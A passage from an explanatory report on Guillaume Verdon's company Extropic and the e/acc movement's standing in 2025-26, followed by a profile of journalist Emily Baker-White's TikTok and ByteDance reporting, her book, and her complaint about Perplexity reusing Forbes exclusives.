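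He also said he decided to turn the attack to his advantage. He went on podcasts to spread the message "further than it could have ever gone", and he thinks the attention helped Extropic hire some of its best people. Both claims are plausible, since a chip startup competes for engineers with companies that can pay far more, and fame attracts applicants at little cost. But he was a founder promoting his company to a friendly host, and he can't know who would have applied anyway.

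It's even harder to show that fame helped Extropic raise money. SiliconANGLE's *Normal Computing raises $50M to tackle the soaring energy demands* (2026) describes another startup trying to change how AI chips use physics. Normal Computing had raised more than $85 million by March 2026, about six times Extropic's seed round, without an internet movement behind it. Investors were evidently interested in this kind of hardware itself.

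According to a company announcement carried by TechPowerUp, the investors in Extropic's seed round included Garry Tan, one of e/acc's best-known supporters. His support may well have been sincere. But anyone who followed both his account and Beff Jezos's in 2023 would have seen two separate enthusiasts, and by the following spring they could see that Tan had invested in Verdon's company.

### Extropic's chips

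Ordinary chips use energy to suppress the random motion of electrons, because a digital calculation has to give the same answer every time. Extropic wants to make use of the randomness instead. Its thermodynamic sampling units (TSUs) turn the natural noise in transistors into random outputs with probabilities that a programmer chooses. Generative AI needs many such outputs. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks one. Extropic hopes to draw these samples from physical noise with much less energy than conventional processors use.

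Extropic's chip design has changed since Verdon's unmasking. Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* described a prototype made from superconductors, which carry current without resistance but need extreme cooling. By July 2025 Verdon had a silicon chip that worked at room temperature. He said it was 1,000 to 10,000 times more energy-efficient than existing hardware, though only for probabilistic algorithms. He planned to ship development kits to between 200 and 1,000 early customers by the end of that summer, and to launch a much larger, "widely accessible" chip in 2026.

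The company has made progress, but more slowly than that. Briefly's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza*, a digest of a WIRED story, reports that Extropic shared its first working chip with a handful of partners, including leading AI labs, weather-modelling startups and representatives of several governments. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) described the Z1, presumably the chip Verdon had promised, as its first production-scale chip. But the company was still seeking funding to bring the first Z1 clusters online. It also hoped these clusters would help it discover new AI algorithms suited to the hardware, so the software needed to make the chips widely useful was still partly a research project.

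The funding was to come from the US government. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists up to $75 million for Extropic, out of $874 million for seven semiconductor companies. In return, the Commerce Department would receive a non-controlling minority stake in each company. The letter is non-binding, and the final award depends on further checks and negotiations. Neither side appears to have announced a final award by early December 2026.

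This is an awkward source of money for Verdon. He told The Atlas Society that capitalism allocates capital far better than top-down control, and that he had built Extropic privately because a government lab would be too slow. In July 2026, the month of the letter, the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast Manifold released an interview in which Verdon said the state and the AI labs should remain separate. Extropic's defence is that federal programmes were also the first big customers for integrated circuits, and a small stake in a chip company is far from the merger of government and AI labs that he fears. Still, Verdon publicly thanked the Trump administration while Extropic was waiting for its money. Readers who see Beff Jezos praise the administration's technology policy can take his company's interest into account only because they know who he is. They might eventually have learned his identity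 without Forbes, since Extropic could not stay in stealth forever and somebody might have matched the clues.

### e/acc in 2025 and 2026

Verdon says e/acc has influenced American policy. He told The Atlas Society that it had opposed President Biden's executive order on AI, which he believed would kill open-source AI, and that the Trump administration had been "very supportive of our requests". He credited Andreessen and Elon Musk with the work inside government and described his own part as grassroots. He also pointed out that the vice president had called himself a techno-optimist.

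If Verdon's description is right, policy moved in the direction e/acc wanted, but e/acc may not have caused the change. AI companies and their investors had obvious financial reasons to lobby for lighter rules. Verdon's interviewer recalled that Andreessen endorsed Trump after a meeting in which Biden's advisers seemed to want a few big companies to control AI. As a venture capitalist with stakes in many smaller companies, Andreessen had reason to dislike that plan regardless of e/acc. E/acc more likely gave people who already wanted faster development a slogan and a sense that others agreed with them.

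Effective altruism, e/acc's old enemy, has certainly lost support in Washington. Dhruv Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, reports that in September 2026 an X account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The government may have its own reasons for disliking effective altruists, so this is weak evidence of e/acc's influence. Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, argues more broadly that the belief in a moral duty to build superintelligent AI as fast as possible is no longer confined to the industry's fringes, and that people now treat many conclusions drawn from such beliefs as settled fact. She thinks the beliefs are cult-like.

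Verdon has started to talk about compromise. He told Manifold that every AI lab was a "doomer lab" when he came to the Bay Area, so he had set out to counter them, and that the two sides had now reached "synthesis". He was recording at a conference in Berkeley full of people who fear AI, and said he wanted them to challenge him. In the same conversation he joked that most of them had an anxiety disorder and accused Anthropic, the AI company, of being obsessed with building a single dominant AI. Hsu introduced him as Beff Jezos, stumbled over his real surname, and said he always thought of him as Beff.

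According to Mowshowitz, the writer Alexey Guzey predicted in the week after the Forbes article that the episode would speed up e/acc's demise and that the movement would be gone by the end of 2024. It survived at least in the sense that Verdon was still giving interviews as its founder in 2026, but the number of people who still put "e/acc" in their profiles would be a better measure. Mowshowitz himself made a milder forecast, that people would move on to a different label within a year. He was at least partly right, since Verdon now describes techno-optimism as a close relative of e/acc that sounds more professional and is easier to market in Washington.

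## What else has Baker-White reported, and what has she said about AI?

Baker-White has written far more about TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, than about Beff Jezos. ByteDance employees used her TikTok account to try to find her sources. She became a journalist after working as a lawyer and for two technology companies.

### From criminal defence to journalism

Baker-White studied at Oberlin College and Harvard Law School and clerked for a federal judge, according to the New York Financial Writers' Association. She then had a fellowship at the Federal Community Defender Office in Philadelphia. While investigating a claim of police brutality there, she came across public Facebook posts by several officers. WTVR (2019) reported that she told CNN one of the posts, a meme about a police dog, had "stirred" her. It led her to found the Plain View Project.

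According to the Philadelphia Police Advisory Commission (2020), a city oversight body, Baker-White's team began work on the project in autumn 2017 by obtaining full rosters from eight police departments and searching Facebook for matching profiles. If a profile identified its owner as a police officer, the team saved any public post that could undermine trust in the police. The database they released in June 2019 included more than 300 serving Philadelphia officers.

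As a result, St. Louis fired two officers and Philadelphia's police commissioner announced plans to fire 13, according to Injustice Watch's *In Plain View* (2019). A Philadelphia judge threw out a drug-dealing conviction because of a post by the arresting officer. Another officer sued for defamation and lost because he couldn't show "actual malice", which in American law means publishing a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.

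The database was incomplete, as the commission found more posts by 108 of the officers and 15 officers whom the project had missed. Choosing the posts also took judgement. A senior police leader speculated that the project was meant to ostracise conservative officers. The project's website warned that the posts were "open to various interpretations", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

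Forbes said it also first found Verdon's name by matching public profiles to real people. But the police officers had a weaker claim to privacy than he did, because they held public power and had posted openly as police.

Baker-White also worked in technology policy. At Facebook, she advised product teams on balancing free expression and safety and helped assess whether algorithmic ranking tools were fair and effective, according to Talking Biz News. She was a senior policy manager at Spotify before taking her first journalism job, at BuzzFeed News. Her TikTok articles disclose both jobs, which is sensible because Facebook competes with TikTok.

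Baker-White moved to Forbes in July 2022. Paul Barrett, a former journalist who teaches law at New York University, wrote in February 2026 that she was still there (Barrett (2026), in *Information Looking for People*). It is unclear whether she was still at Forbes at the end of that year.

### Who could see Americans' TikTok data?

Baker-White's BuzzFeed News article of 17 June 2022 showed that employees in China could access Americans' TikTok data wherever the company stored it. This made TikTok's long-standing promise to store that data in the United States much less reassuring to people worried about privacy. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the record* (2023), from a hearing on TikTok, include this article and four of her later ones for Forbes.

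She had obtained recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, along with screenshots and other documents that supported them. In 14 statements, nine employees indicated that engineers in China had access to American data from at least September 2021 to January 2022. One director said a "Master Admin" in Beijing had "access to everything". In October 2021, a TikTok executive had told the Senate under oath that an American security team decided who got access. But eight employees described cases in which American staff had to ask colleagues in China how the data was flowing.

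The recordings did not show that the Chinese government had obtained any data. Baker-White acknowledged that most of the access they described was part of Project Texas, TikTok's effort to stop staff in China from seeing sensitive American data. TikTok planned to keep that data on servers managed by Oracle, an American company. This makes the access less sinister than the headline may suggest, but it still contradicted the impression TikTok had given lawmakers.

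TikTok answered Baker-White's detailed questions with a short general statement about its security. Shortly before publication, it announced that it was now routing all its American traffic to Oracle's servers. The following month, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether TikTok had deceived lawmakers.

### How ByteDance tracked her

ByteDance began looking for the source of the recordings that summer. Baker-White described its method in a 2023 interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, *TikTok was scared and freaked out*. Employees looked up the IP addresses linked to her private TikTok account and compared them with those of their colleagues. An IP address identifies an internet connection, so a match could mean that she and an employee had used the same Wi-Fi in a café or library. The search failed, and Baker-White said she never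 took electronic devices to meetings with sources, only a pen and paper.

She learned of the surveillance from someone inside the company and then saw internal documents that confirmed it. In her first Forbes article about it, on 20 October 2022, she reported only that ByteDance's internal audit team in Beijing had planned to monitor the locations of particular Americans, including at least two who had never worked for the company. She wrote that it was unclear whether the team had collected the data. Forbes withheld the purpose of the surveillance to protect its sources, so readers had to take a lot on trust. TikTok responded that it had never "targeted" journalists and could not monitor people in the way the article suggested.

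Two more articles that autumn drew on documents about the same department. On 25 October Baker-White reported that the department had repeatedly investigated Roland Cloutier, the TikTok security chief whose job included limiting Chinese access to American data. The auditors alleged that he had steered contracts to friends, while some employees thought the auditors just wanted an excuse to remove him. Forbes acknowledged that it had seen nothing that settled the question.

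The other article, published on 28 November, was based on a fraud assessment that the department had prepared from about 90 interviews. The department warned that the company often could not check whether what it told governments was correct. It also found more than $1.38 billion in payments for which the project name field contained only "NULL". ByteDance called the document outdated and largely inaccurate, but didn't tell Forbes which points were wrong.

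On 22 December ByteDance admitted the tracking. An internal investigation had found that employees improperly obtained the data of two reporters, Baker-White and one at the Financial Times, and of a small number of people connected to them. ByteDance fired its chief internal auditor, Chris Lepitak, and two other employees. Lepitak's superior in China, Song Ye, resigned. Forbes had seen documents indicating that the team also tracked two of Baker-White's colleagues, Katharine Schwab and Richard Nieva, but ByteDance said it had found no evidence of that.

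The admission confirmed her main claim, but it came from an audit by a law firm that had previously represented TikTok. Three weeks later, Reporters Without Borders complained in *RSF says ByteDance must provide clear, detailed explanations* that the company had given only a very brief account. Baker-White was more forgiving. She appreciated that a TikTok press officer had called to apologise, and she thought ByteDance wouldn't have paid for an investigation and fired people "if they didn't care at all". But she would not say that it could never happen again.

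In March 2023 she reported that the Justice Department and the FBI were investigating the surveillance. An extract in Slashdot's *The FBI And DOJ Are Investigating ByteDance's Use Of TikTok* cites anonymous sources, one saying that prosecutors had subpoenaed information from ByteDance and two saying that the FBI was conducting interviews. Her article disclosed that she was writing about a possible crime against herself, so independent confirmation matters. Three sources confirmed the investigation to ABC News (Mallin and Barr (2023), in *DOJ investigating TikTok owners for possible surveillance of US journalists*), and CBS News confirmed it too. When she spoke to netzpolitik.org, Baker-White knew only that the investigation was continuing.

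### Did her reporting change policy?

Baker-White won the New York Financial Writers' Association's 2024 Impact Award for her TikTok articles. Politicians in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand often cited them while restricting the app, according to Roush (2025), in *NYFWA Impact winner Baker-White discusses TikTok coverage*. Roush includes the 2024 American law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business as one of these restrictions.

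Members of Congress have cited Baker-White's work beyond the five articles in the hearing record. In the same month that Forbes named Verdon, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) asked the FBI for a classified briefing and cited another of her articles, which reported that the Chinese government had inspected a platform holding TikTok's corporate secrets.

The campaign against TikTok began before her reporting. American officials began a national security review in 2019, and President Trump threatened a ban in 2020. Before her reporting, officials were mostly worried about what ByteDance might do with its access. She gave them an example of employees misusing that access, and it was hard for ByteDance to dismiss because it came from the company's own documents.

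Her view of TikTok is milder than that of many politicians who cite her. She told netzpolitik.org that the app shares many problems with American social networks, and that China could legally buy Americans' data from brokers. She thinks TikTok poses an extra danger because ByteDance employees in China can't refuse a demand from their government. She also thought members of Congress treated TikTok's chief executive unfairly by asking him questions without letting him answer.

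### Her book

Norton published Baker-White's book *Every Screen on the Planet: The War Over TikTok* in September 2025. It follows ByteDance from its founding by Zhang Yiming, an engineer who wanted to replace "people looking for information" with "information looking for people". TikTok's algorithm does this by using people's past behaviour to predict which videos they will enjoy, so they don't have to search or follow friends.

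Pan Macmillan's page for the book, *Every Screen on the Planet*, quotes the Financial Times calling it "engaging" and "excellent", and the historian Chris Miller calling Baker-White "a heroic reporter". Publishers select favorable quotes, but an independent review in Kirkus Reviews also called the book "well-researched".

Barrett found it "useful but odd". He thought Baker-White had documented years of deception by TikTok and then treated it as unimportant. She repeatedly describes Zhang's position as "impossible" when Chinese officials demanded censorship, but Barrett replied that nobody forced Zhang to sell the app in America or lie about who controlled it. He also thought she dismissed the harm social media does to children. She notes that "the web" has endangered some children and helped others. Barrett considered this an evasion, because the complaint is about how social media companies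 design their apps.

The point about lying is good, because pressure from Beijing doesn't explain why the company misled Americans. Barrett thinks Baker-White is too kind to technology executives, which is nearly the reverse of Solana's complaint that she had been unfairly hostile to e/acc.

Schwartz (2026) reviewed the book for The Nation in *TikTok's Incomplete Story*, calling it "well-reported but thin on analysis" and partly blaming the timing. The book ends in April 2025 and treats an American spin-off of TikTok as unlikely because freeing the algorithm from ByteDance's oversight would be so hard. Trump announced a proposal for one in September, the month the book came out, and the new ownership structure followed in January 2026. Baker-White's forecast was wrong, though ByteDance kept 19.9% of the American business. Schwartz also notes that Baker-White found no evidence that TikTok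 had misused personal data on a large scale or on the Chinese government's orders.

### Chips, immigration and AI apps

Some of her reporting shows that people had more influence over what TikTok users saw than the algorithm's reputation suggests. In January 2023 she revealed that TikTok staff could use a "heating" button to make chosen videos go viral, and an extract from her book describes the twentysomething curators who helped shape the recommendation engine.

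In 2025 she also wrote about chip companies. Prowly, a media database, lists an article reporting that Intel had partnered with Uniview, Hikvision and Cloudwalk, Chinese surveillance firms under US sanctions. The US government was then taking a 10% stake in Intel. Another article reported that Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, was advertising partnerships with firms partly owned by the Chinese Communist Party. One was ZTE, which is effectively barred from selling its products in the United States. Working with such firms isn't necessarily illegal, and a partnership can range from joint research to a logo on a website.

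In "TikTok Won't Say If It's Giving ICE Your Data", Baker-White reported that TikTok had changed its policies in a way that made it easier to share users' information with governments. TikTok didn't answer her questions about the change, so it's unclear whether it has given any data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency. She also reported that ByteDance was quietly launching AI apps in the United States while Trump held off enforcing the law against it.

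### What she has said about AI

Baker-White's best-known public remark about AI was a complaint about an AI company's use of her own reporting. In May 2024 Perplexity, an AI search engine whose backers include Jeff Bezos, launched Pages, a feature that turned search results into encyclopedia-style entries. The following month Forbes journalists found that it had produced pages based closely on their exclusives. One was about a secret drone project run by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and another repeated Baker-White's reporting on TikTok and hacking. GZERO Media reported that the drone page had received nearly 18,000 views and that Perplexity credited its sources only through small, easy-to-miss logos.

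According to Semafor, Forbes executive editor John Paczkowski wrote on X that Perplexity "rips off most of our reporting", though he acknowledged that it cited Forbes. Baker-White objected that her article was investigative work, "sourced painstakingly from whistleblowing company insiders", and that AI couldn't do such reporting.

She was describing the AI of June 2024, and she may think differently now. Her TikTok articles illustrate what she meant, because they depended on frightened employees trusting her with recordings and documents, and a search engine could summarise the articles only after she had published them. But her remark doesn't settle how much of a published story an AI company may reuse, or what it owes the publisher. Semafor reported that Perplexity was already planning to share revenue with publishers.

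Baker-White has said very little in public about alignment or existential risk from AI. Her critical article on e/acc doesn't reveal her view, because many people who think the movement is silly aren't afraid of AI either.
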